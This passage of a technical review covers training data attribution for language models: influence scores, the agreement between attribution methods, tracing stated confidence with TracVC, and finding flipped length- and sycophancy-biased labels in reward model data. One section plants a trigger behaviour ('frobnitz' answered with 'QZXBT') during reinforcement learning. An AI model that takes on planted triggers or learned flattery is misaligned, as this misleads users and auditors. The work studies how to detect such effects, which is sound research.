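Rewriting even random examples as compliance cut the score drastically, so the new text, rather than the selection, accounts for much of that effect. Selection mattered more on another benchmark, HarmBench, where compliant rewrites of helpful examples lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.416, while those of random examples lowered it to 0.631.

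These results support using influence scores to find where new responses would change a behaviour, but not to predict what deletion would do. A rewritten example has a different gradient from the original, so the paper does not treat rewriting as a test of the influence estimate. Retraining on corrected preference labels, which researchers have tried with reward models, also changes what the model learns from an example.

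The weak effects of deletion have two possible explanations. EK-FAC may have estimated the change in log-likelihood badly, or it may have estimated it well while the model's tendency to abstain depended on something else. The reported results cover only abstention, so telling these apart would require also measuring the log-likelihood of the target replies after each retraining.

Changing the target of the influence score can help. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier work found that the usual loss target picks out examples related to generic concepts in the query instead of the trait under study. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses a target based on a concept inside the model. In its experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets that cause misalignment, filtered the data by several attribution methods and had a language model rate how "evil"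 the retrained model was. The concept target gave the best results on all four datasets.

### Whether attribution methods agree

If retraining is impractical, an auditor might compare several attribution methods and trust the examples that all of them rank highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* examines how often 12 methods agree on seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with LoRA for five tasks. The methods use four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, and shared words.

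Each method scored 1,000 random documents per model and task. Rankings from methods of the same kind agreed moderately at best, and gradient-based rankings had almost no correlation with embedding-based ones. These patterns were fairly stable across models, so the disagreement does not seem to come from one unusual model.

Two methods could disagree about the full ranking but still agree on which of two documents matters more. To test this, the study used the difference between one method's scores for two documents to predict which of them another method would score higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings. Even two gradient methods, one of which used the Hessian, agreed on only 56% of pairs for general instruction data, where guessing would give 50%.

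High accuracy on this test does not guarantee similar rankings. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that rank documents in opposite orders would predict each other perfectly. An auditor looking for the top ten documents would get completely different lists from the two methods.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are correct, because they can share a mistake. Methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings all tended to group safety refusals with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. Both are standard replies that don't solve a task, but a page about cutoff dates is unlikely to be why a model refuses to give dangerous advice.

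### Attribution in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own responses to prompts. A reward function scores the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Removing an early response would therefore change the model that generates the later ones. Anyone estimating the effect of a removal has to specify whether the later responses stay fixed or the changed model generates them again. Influence functions assume they stay fixed.

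Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution using a planted behaviour and a set of checks called BehaviorTrace. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", starting from ten supervised examples. In the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, half of the responses were eligible for a reward boost if they contained "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched setup, removing the boosted responses and retraining reduced the behaviour's frequency by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points with three random seeds. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

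Attribution by the cosine between gradients found the boosted responses about as precisely as ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no target. With the three seeds, the cosine ranking had a precision of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.42, and the size ranking had 0.42, 0.40 and 0.39. Chance was about 0.09.

Gradient size was enough because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, scales rewards. For each group of responses to the same prompt, it subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8 become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, as would rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Four equal rewards all become zero, and the model learns nothing from them. The bonus created differences between rewards, so steps with boosted responses tended to have larger gradients, whatever the responses were about.

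The scores therefore identified steps in which the model learned something, not the responses that taught it "QZXBT". Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method performed at about chance. The methods could hardly have done better, because the experiment recorded only one gradient per step, shared by all responses in that step.

Nautiyal then computed separate gradients for new responses from saved models, and measured how often gradient direction and gradient size each ranked a response containing "QZXBT" above one without it. After an adjustment for fluency, direction succeeded 49%, 62% and 63% of the time with the three seeds, and size 73%, 52% and 74%. On a fresh batch of responses from the second model, direction's success rate fell from 62% to 53%, close to chance. An auditor who ran the experiment once could have concluded that only direction works, that only size works,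 or that both do.

The target gradient for "QZXBT" was consistently more similar to the gradients of the trigger tokens when it was computed where the model had actually written "QZXBT" than when "QZXBT" was placed at the very start of a reply. The cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 in the first case and −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 in the second. An auditor who invents an example of a behaviour, instead of taking one from the model's own responses, could therefore miss the relevant data. The test involved a single unusual token, so the result may not extend to behaviours spread over a whole response.

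### Retraining tests of a confidence target

All of these experiments use answer targets or measure changes in behaviour. A literature search found no experiment that selects training data by a confidence target, removes that data and retrains a language model to see whether its uncertainty changes as predicted. The closest match, *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), studies confidence that a model states in words. The abstention experiments are also related, but their target is the log-likelihood of particular replies, and a model can have high entropy over possible answers without ever saying that it doesn't know.

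Researchers could run such a test with existing methods. The entropy of the next-token distribution varies smoothly with the parameters, so MAGIC can use it as a target. Retraining on different subsets takes the most compute in any test, and anyone who has kept the retrained models from an experiment that targeted answers could reuse them to measure entropy.

In the meantime, the grammar experiments allow a partial inference. Each pair of sentences is a choice between two answers, so influence on the margin determines influence on the entropy, and the sign depends on which sentence the model prefers. Dai and colleagues' models chose correctly only 31% of the time on questions testing word order in main clauses. If removing the supporting sentences lowered the margin on every one of these pairs, it would strengthen the models' preference for the wrong sentence on most of them and so make the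 models more certain.

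## Tracing the confidence a language model states in words

A statement like "I am 90% sure" is itself an output, so its log-probability can serve as an answer target, unlike the entropy over possible answers, which the model never writes down. But the log-probability of one number doesn't show whether training data made the model sound more or less certain. Suppose a model that has just answered "Sydney" would state a confidence of 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. One batch of training examples moves 0.2 of the probability from "0.9" to "1.0", and another moves it from "0.9" to "0.5". Both batches lower the log-probability of "0.9" from −0.51 to −0.92, but the average stated confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.92 with the first and falls to 0.82 with the second. This average varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so an influence function could use it as a target.

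### Stated confidence and the probability of the answer

Models often state much more confidence than their output probabilities suggest. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. How well each measure matches accuracy can also depend on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two by expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On a knowledge test in African languages, the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two errors were about equal.

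Stated confidence is also usually worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one (guessing would give 0.5). For four models that answered without a reasoning step, the figure was 0.62 to 0.80 for answer probability and 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated as a category such as "almost certain". For reasoning models, however, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons, possibly because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of reasoning and the probability of the final answer reflects little of it.

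Such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers measure the answer's probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer. The average answer probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the answer probability or the stated confidence was better calibrated. An auditor who wants to compare the data behind an answer with the data behind a stated confidence should therefore compute both targets in the original exchange.

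Stated confidence seems to be more closely related to whether a model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is correct. After collecting answers and confidences, Kumaran showed each model its answer again and let it either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, while answer probability showed no such difference. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces stated confidence to model components that respond to the answer the model has committed to, but hardly to whether that answer is true.

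Stated confidence also depends on more than the answer's probability. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that six measures of answer log-probability together explained 10% of the variation in the confidence stated by Gemma 3 27B, while the model's internal activations just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers copied these activations from a question with high stated confidence into one with low stated confidence, the model stated higher confidence on the second question. The training data that made "Sydney" probable may therefore differ from the data that made the model say it was 95% sure.

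### How TracVC works

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* introduces TracVC, a method for tracing a model's stated confidence to training text about the subject of the question and training text about expressing confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth applied it to OLMo and Llama models with public training data, using 4,817 questions from five datasets.

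TracVC prompts the model twice, first for only the answer to a question, then for the probability that the answer is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. The model always outputs its most likely next token, so repeating the prompts should give the same answer and the same number.

A keyword search called BM25 then retrieves two sets of ten training examples. The content-related set matches the words of the question and answer, and the confidence-related set matches the words of the second prompt and the stated number. TracVC searches the pre-training and post-training data separately. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, the content-related examples included a page about the prisoner Frank Morris. The confidence-related examples included documentation for speech recognition software that reports a "confidence between 0.0 and 1.0".

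TracVC scores a training example by the cosine similarity between two loss gradients, one for that example and one for the exchange with the model. Both gradients are taken only with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. The method adapts TracIn, which sums gradient dot products over training checkpoints, but uses only the finished model.

Finally, TracVC compares every content-related example with every confidence-related one, giving 100 pairs per question for each body of training data. Over all questions, it counts the pairs in which the content-related example scores higher and divides by the number in which it scores lower. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth call this ratio content groundness. They use an aggregate because scores for individual examples can be noisy. A ratio above 1 means that the content-related example scores higher more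 often than lower. The last column below converts the combined ratio into a share of pairs, ignoring ties.

| Model | Pre-training data | Post-training data | Combined | Pairs won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth conclude that larger models do not ground their confidence in content more than smaller ones do. They suggest that larger models may pick up superficial patterns more easily, but the experiment included only one model above 8 billion parameters, so it cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

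The researchers compared versions of each model after successive stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, training on human or AI preferences, and, for most models, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The later stages raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and the Llama model but not for the two OLMo2 models. They generally did not move a model's ratio from one side of 1 to the other, which the researchers take as a sign that pre-training matters more.

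The researchers' main conclusion is that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. In the doctoral thesis *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, Xia (2026) repeats this interpretation but calls the analysis an initial step and recommends testing more models and other influence methods.

### Whether the score isolates confidence

The loss in TracVC covers much more than the stated confidence. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the answer, $r$ the request for a confidence and $c$ the number the model states. The loss on the full exchange splits into four parts:

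$$-\ln P(q)\;-\;\ln P(a\mid q)\;-\;\ln P(r\mid q,a)\;-\;\ln P(c\mid q,a,r).$$

Only the last part concerns the stated confidence. The third part measures how well the model predicts the researchers' request, which is 21 words long, while the stated confidence is a single number. Most of the search terms for the confidence-related set also came from that request. A training example could therefore score highly because it makes phrases such as "between 0.0 and 1.0" more predictable, even if it has no effect on which number the model states.

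Xia, Schoenegger and Roth also computed the ratios with the stated confidence left out of the exchange.

| Model | With stated confidence | Without stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 1.17 |

They interpret the small differences as evidence that the method is robust to changes in the stated number. But a score meant to explain that number should depend on it, and these ratios are nearly the same when there is no number to explain. More likely, the question, answer and request dominate the gradient. The model's tendency to pick the most likely number could strengthen this effect, because tokens predicted with high probability usually contribute small gradients.

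A small example shows how this can hide the relevant data. Suppose the gradient has two components, one for the earlier text and one for the stated number, and the exchange has the gradient (1, 0.1). A training page with gradient (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the exchange, and a page with gradient (0, 1), which affects only the stated number, has a similarity of 0.10. Leaving out the number changes these scores to 1 and 0, which keeps the ranking the same, while using only the number reverses it.

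The near-equal ratios don't prove that this happened in every case, because individual scores could have changed in both directions and cancelled out in the total. Correlating the two versions of the score across training examples would show whether they did.

TracVC uses embedding gradients, which also make the score depend on shared words. It follows Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) in this. Their paper, *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, shows that such a score is a sum over the words that appear in both texts, including any shared start and end markers. The gradients also carry information from the later layers, so the score is more than a word count. Yeh and colleagues tested it by deleting high-scoring examples and retraining text classifiers, and it did much better than scores from the last layer. However, a classifier's loss concerns only a label, so those tests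 don't show that the score can isolate one number at the end of a longer exchange.

A related test from the same Vienna group gives another reason for caution. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, used gradient cosines to find a training example among five candidates with similar wording. With embedding gradients, accuracy was 99.3% when the query was a paraphrase of the example, but only 23.1% when the model had written its own response to a paraphrased prompt. Guessing would give 20%. TracVC's exchanges also contain text that the model wrote, but the comparison is imperfect because the original example may not be the one that most influenced a new response, and the test's responses were much longer than TracVC's short answers.

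### Which examples TracVC could find

TracVC can credit only examples that the keyword search retrieves. If thousands of quiz questions with unqualified answers taught a model to sound certain, most would share no words with either the question about Australia or the request for a probability. They would appear in neither set, so the ratio would not reflect their influence.

Some of the retrieved pages may not have been in the training data. For all three OLMo models, TracVC searched a public index of Dolma v1.7. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, report that 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in the OLMo 2 pre-training mix came from a different collection of web pages, DCLM-Baseline. The two collections may overlap, but the mismatch makes the pre-training ratios for OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-13B doubtful. The post-training ratios don't have this problem, and they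 also put OLMo2-13B below 1 and the other two models above 1.

The result for OLMo2-13B also depends on how the researchers summarise the scores. More than half of its single most influential examples were confidence-related pages from the pre-training data, which is consistent with the ratio, but content-related examples had higher average scores. A few strongly negative scores could produce this pattern. For example, if three confidence-related examples score 0.10, 0.10 and −0.30, and three content-related ones each score 0.05, the top example is confidence-related and the confidence-related example scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, but the confidence-related average is lower.

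### Whether content makes confidence justified

Even if influence could be measured perfectly, the ratio would not show whether a model's confidence is justified. The travel pages that treat Sydney as Australia's chief city are content-related, so a model that became certain of "Sydney" by reading them would count as well grounded. Confidence-related data can also be useful, because a model has to learn somewhere that 0.9 means being right nine times out of ten. General examples of calibrated forecasts could teach this without mentioning Australia.

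Judging whether a model knows when confidence is justified requires comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth compared the ratio with accuracy but not with calibration. The ratio did not correlate significantly with accuracy across datasets. For OLMo2-13B alone, it was higher on questions the model answered correctly, with a correlation of 0.53. Neither result shows that models with low ratios are more overconfident than models with high ones.

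The evidence from inside Gemma also suggests that models may do more than imitate confident language. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma forms an internal assessment of its answer before it reaches the request for its confidence. A number based on that assessment is more than a stock phrase prompted by the word "probability", although the assessment can be inaccurate and OLMo2-13B may work differently.

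### A cleaner test

A cleaner test would hold the answer fixed and take the gradient of the confidence tokens alone. The context would be the question, the answer "Sydney" and the request, and the target would be $\ln P(c\mid q,a,r)$ or the average stated confidence. Kim and Kang already measure confidence in a similar way, by inserting an answer and letting the model write only the probability. Reinserting a model's own answer changed its stated confidence by at most 0.022 in any setting, so the procedure itself has little effect.

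Researchers could then replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" and score the same training examples again, this time without limiting the candidates to keyword matches. Examples that raise the stated confidence for both answers probably make the model sound certain in general, while those that raise it for only one are more likely to concern that answer.

These scores would still need a retraining test, which TracVC also lacks. Researchers could fine-tune a model several times with and without the highest-scoring examples, then measure its stated confidence in a fixed set of answers. Removing examples that teach only a confident tone should lower stated confidence about equally for right and wrong answers. If removal instead narrows the gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers, the examples had helped the model recognise when it was right. Recording the probability the model assigns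 to each answer in the same runs would show whether removal changed that probability, the stated confidence, or both.

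## Finding biased labels behind reward model judgments

A chat model's answer and its stated confidence appear in separate words, but a reward model's score combines both in one number. Developers train a reward model on preference labels, which record which of two responses to a prompt a person or another model judged better. They then use its scores to train a chat model. If the labels favour long or flattering responses, the chat model can learn to produce them, so an auditor may want to find the labels responsible.

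### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, called its reward. The probability that the first of two responses is better depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Reward model training minimises $-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. The sign of the reward gap shows which answer the model scores higher, and the sigmoid of the gap is the probability the model assigns to the chosen answer being preferred. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of −3 gives 0.05. The gap is the margin of a two-answer model, so for any single comparison, a training example's influence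 on the margin determines its influence on the entropy.

The probability that one response is better than another does not show how precisely the training data determine the gap between their rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods that measure this epistemic uncertainty by putting an upper and a lower bound on each reward. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, so the first is better with probability 0.73. If each reward could be off by 0.2 in either direction, the probability could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.80. If each could be off by 1, the range is 0.27 to 0.95, so the data do not determine which response is better.

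Many of these methods train several copies of the model and use the standard deviation of their rewards. This can overstate uncertainty about a preference because training determines only the difference between two responses' rewards. If one copy gives the responses rewards of 2 and 1 and another gives them 12 and 11, both copies predict the same preference with the same strength, but their rewards vary widely. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps the rewards of its ensembles near zero.

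### Searching for flipped labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted biased labels in preference data and tested whether influence functions could find them. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in two experiments:

- For length bias, they took a fifth of the pairs and flipped the label wherever the shorter response had won. This changed 6.56% of all labels.
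- For sycophancy bias, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how sycophantic each response was, from 1 to 5. They flipped the label if the winner was the less sycophantic response by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of labels.

They also built validation sets that reward the opposite preference. The "Concise" set contains 2,629 held-out pairs in which the shorter response won, and the "Less Sycophantic" set contains 171 in which the less sycophantic response won. The attribution target was the total validation loss, which is an answer target. A training pair with a high score raises that loss, so the method flags it as suspect.

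To make this computation practical, Min and colleagues approximated the inverse Hessian with DataInf and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the scores took another 92 seconds.

The table compares influence scores with four other detectors. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show the share of unflipped pairs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 80% of the flips.

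| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | False alarms, length | False alarms, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on validation loss | 0.800 | 0.711 | 34% | 51% |
| Self-confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 | 64% | 70% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 67% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 72% | 76% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 | 70% | 77% |

Influence scores clearly performed best, but an auditor using them would still have to read many pairs. Catching 80% of the flips would require checking about 5,500 pairs for length, of which some 790 were flipped, and about 7,800 pairs for sycophancy, of which 500 were flipped. At the same false alarm rate, influence scores also had a higher detection rate than GPT-4o prompted to judge the pairs, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

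A simple rule, flagging every pair in which the longer response won, would have beaten the other four detectors on length bias. It would catch every flipped label, because all the flipped pairs favour the longer response. Making the longer response win in a fifth of the data changed 6.56% of labels, which implies that the shorter response had won in about a third of the original pairs. From these figures, the rule's AUC would be about 0.64. Influence scores did better, but the paper's comparison does not include this rule.

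### What the validation set contributes

The scores depend heavily on the choice of validation set. When Min and colleagues used held-out pairs in which the longer response won, the AUC for length flips fell from 0.800 to 0.202, because the method now flagged pairs that favoured short responses. The wrong validation set would therefore direct an auditor away from the biased labels.

The reference pairs also need to resemble the training data. With 145 pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, in which the more helpful response was also the shorter one, the AUC was 0.620. The number of pairs mattered less, and about 50 from the original source were enough for good detection.

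*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) instead draws 100 validation pairs at random from held-out summary comparisons. Random sampling requires no hypothesis about the bias, but the sample carries whatever bias the labellers had. If they favoured long summaries throughout, a training pair that teaches the reward model to prefer length would lower the validation loss and look helpful.

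Preference data are also harder to search than simple images. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found over 90% of the wrong labels among handwritten digits with less than 1% false positives, but it separated wrong labels from correct ones much less clearly on chest X-rays.

### What the uncertainty baselines measured

The entropy and self-confidence baselines measure the reward model's uncertainty about the training pair itself, whereas a confidence target would measure how a training pair changes the model's uncertainty at a query. Min and colleagues did not test a confidence target, so the baselines' results do not show that confidence targets are worse than answer targets.

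Self-confidence is the probability the model gives to the response labelled better, and a low value makes the pair suspect. Entropy, as the paper defines it, is highest when the model gives both responses equal probability. It ignores the label, so a pair gets 0.325 nats whether the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. If a label is flipped and the model strongly favours the other response, self-confidence flags the pair but entropy does not. Both can miss a flipped label that the model has learned to fit.

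The influence method also had information that these two baselines lacked, because its validation set specified which bias to look for. That alone does not explain its lead, since the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors used the same validation sets. These detectors compared the model's activations on training and validation pairs, and Min and colleagues even chose the layer that gave each detector the best AUC.

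The two-answer calculation suggests that a summed entropy target would have worked poorly here, because entropy effects on queries the model gets right can cancel those on queries it gets wrong. The reward model trained on the length-biased labels got 49.9% of the Concise pairs right, so about half of the entropy effects would have the opposite sign to the other half. Min and colleagues could test this by reusing their compressed training gradients with a new target.

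### Correcting the labels

Min and colleagues then flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model. They flipped half as many labels as they had planted, then the same number, then one and a half times as many. The table gives the accuracy for length bias. The last column averages the other two, weighted by the number of pairs in each set.

| Training labels | Shorter response won | Longer response won | All validation pairs |
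|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

The corrections made the model favour short responses more often, but they barely improved its overall accuracy. Every figure in the last column is also below the 50% that guessing would give. Either these reward models learned very little about which responses people preferred, or something is wrong with the reported accuracies.

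The sycophancy results are more encouraging. After the largest correction, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on the Less Sycophantic set (28 more correct verdicts) and fell from 74% to 68% on 150 pairs in which the more sycophantic response had won (9 fewer). However, the Less Sycophantic set was used both to choose which labels to flip and to measure the improvement, so some gain was to be expected.

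Flipping a label is also a stronger intervention than deleting the pair. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability $p$, the pair pulls on the margin with strength $1-p$. Deletion removes this pull, while flipping replaces it with a pull of strength $p$ in the other direction, for a total change of 1. At $p = 0.9$, flipping changes the training signal ten times as much as deletion. The retraining results therefore do not test the effect of deleting the pairs.

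Better evidence comes from a survey on the original data, in which no labels had been deliberately flipped. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, judged pairs without seeing the existing labels.

| Pairs judged | Annotators disagreed with label | Agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 by influence, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 by influence, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
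| Random 100, sycophancy | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The influence scores found questionable labels at 3.6 times the random rate for length and 1.7 times for sycophancy. But disagreement with a label does not prove the label wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that 50 online participants agreed with existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time. When the study secretly swapped a participant's chosen response for the other one, participants missed 91% of the swaps and often justified a choice they had not made.

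Even a correction that works on held-out pairs could cause a different problem once a chat model trains on the new rewards. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. They prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of audit pairs can show whether a bias was removed or replaced with another. Their experiment used a penalty, not corrected labels, but a gain on the Concise set is also a score on fixed pairs, so it has the same limitation. They recommend also using the new reward to train a model or select responses, then tracking several traits, such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

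### A preference pair and its flipped twin

Information loss does not depend on the training labels as long as the surrogate stays fixed. The following derivation applies Tailor and colleagues' formula to preference pairs, which they do not do.

Take a training pair of responses A and B. Let $\phi$ be the gradient of the reward gap between them, A minus B, and let $p$ be the probability the model gives to A. Let $\phi_*$ be the gradient of the gap at a query, which is another pair of responses. If the label says that A is better, the training loss is $-\ln p$ and its gradient is $-(1-p)\phi$. If the label says B, the loss is $-\ln(1-p)$ and its gradient is $p\,\phi$. The influence of the pair on the query's margin is then

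$$\mathcal{I}_m(\text{A wins}) = (1-p)\,\phi_*^\top H^{-1}\phi, \qquad \mathcal{I}_m(\text{B wins}) = -p\,\phi_*^\top H^{-1}\phi.$$

The two labels push the verdict in opposite directions. If $\phi_*^\top H^{-1}\phi = 2$ and $p = 0.8$, the scores are 0.4 and −1.6, so the label that contradicts the model has four times the effect.

Information loss depends only on the pair's squared covariance with the query and the variance of the pair's own gap. If the pair were written as winner minus loser, flipping the label would turn $\phi$ into $-\phi$ but would change neither quantity. The pair therefore gets the same score with either label.

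The same is true of a Bayesian reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood instead of regression. In *RewardUQ*, the curvature that determines epistemic uncertainty is

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. Flipping a label reverses $d_i$ and swaps $p_i$ with $1-p_i$, which leaves $H$ unchanged as long as the parameters are fixed.

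Retraining would change the parameters and could break the tie. Suppose a dataset contains many copies of one comparison. If half of the labels contradict the other half, the model settles near $p = 0.5$, where each copy contributes a weight of 0.25. If 90% of the labels agree, it settles near $p = 0.9$, where each copy contributes only 0.09. Surprisingly, the contradictory labels leave less epistemic uncertainty about the gap, because they are firm evidence that it is near zero.

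Some confidence targets depend on labels. The entropy of the verdict at the query, for example, depends on the verdict's margin, so the two versions of the pair have opposite effects on that entropy unless the query is an exact tie. An auditor could also use information loss to choose which comparisons to read and then judge their labels manually.

### What the size of the gap reveals

Label errors can shrink the gap between a reward model's scores for the better and worse response long before they often change which response it scores higher. Wu swapped random labels in Anthropic's preference data and trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average gap halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and when 32.6% were wrong for the larger one. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

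The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. Suppose people prefer one response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. If 16.3% of the labels are swapped at random, that response wins only 77% of the recorded comparisons, and the best-fitting gap falls by 45% to 1.21. The preferred response still gets the higher reward, and this remains true until half of the labels are swapped.

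An auditor could notice this damage by tracking the size of the gaps, but not by checking accuracy alone. However, the gaps do not show which labels are wrong, and they also shrink when people honestly disagree. In Wu's experiments, detecting the damage required either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

Reward models vary widely in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and accuracy:

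- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline and 5.2% for its own method.
- *WildReward* (2026) reports 2.8%, after using half of a benchmark to convert score gaps into probabilities and testing on the other half.
- *RewardUQ* found errors below 10% for four uncertainty methods on two sizes of model. No method was best in every setting, and starting from a model already trained to predict rewards often mattered more than the choice of method.

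A well-calibrated model can still make biased judgments. If a model always assigns a probability of 0.6 to the longer response being better, and the longer response is better 60% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated even though its judgments depend only on length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use "miscalibration" differently, to mean how often a model's verdict conflicts with the human majority. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and found conflicts in 39.4% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated response as worse reduced the rate to 32.5%.

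They also looked for the cause in the training labels of four reward models. When only one of two responses used list formatting, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet the reward models conflicted with people in only about 15% of the comparisons about formatting, and in more than half of those about jargon. The models erred less on formatting, despite the larger imbalance in its labels, because people also liked lists in the test. Counting how often a feature wins in the training data therefore doesn't reliably show how those labels affected the model.

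Developers can also suppress a known bias without looking for the labels that caused it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty during training that limits how much information the model's internal representation carries about a chosen attribute, such as length or sycophancy. Like a targeted validation set, this works only if someone has already identified the bias.

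### Choosing which pairs to label next

Confidence scores ignore labels, so they are better suited to choosing which unlabeled pairs people should label next. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies a similar idea when training a chat model, sending only the comparisons that the reward model is unsure about to a more expensive judge.

Researchers disagree about which pairs are most useful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) chooses near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. This fits the curvature formula, which gives a pair with $p = 0.5$ a weight of 0.25 and one with $p = 0.95$ a weight of about 0.05. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead chose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, using an ensemble's uncertainty to decide which large differences were plausible. Their two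 methods outperformed one that picks the most uncertain pair, and matched or beat existing datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels.

Near-ties also tend to get unreliable labels. Wu found that language models acting as judges were more likely to accept a false account of their own choice when their original preference was weak. In the same study, swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps almost destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. A developer who spends the labelling budget on near-ties may therefore collect the most errors on the pairs where errors most harm the reward signal.

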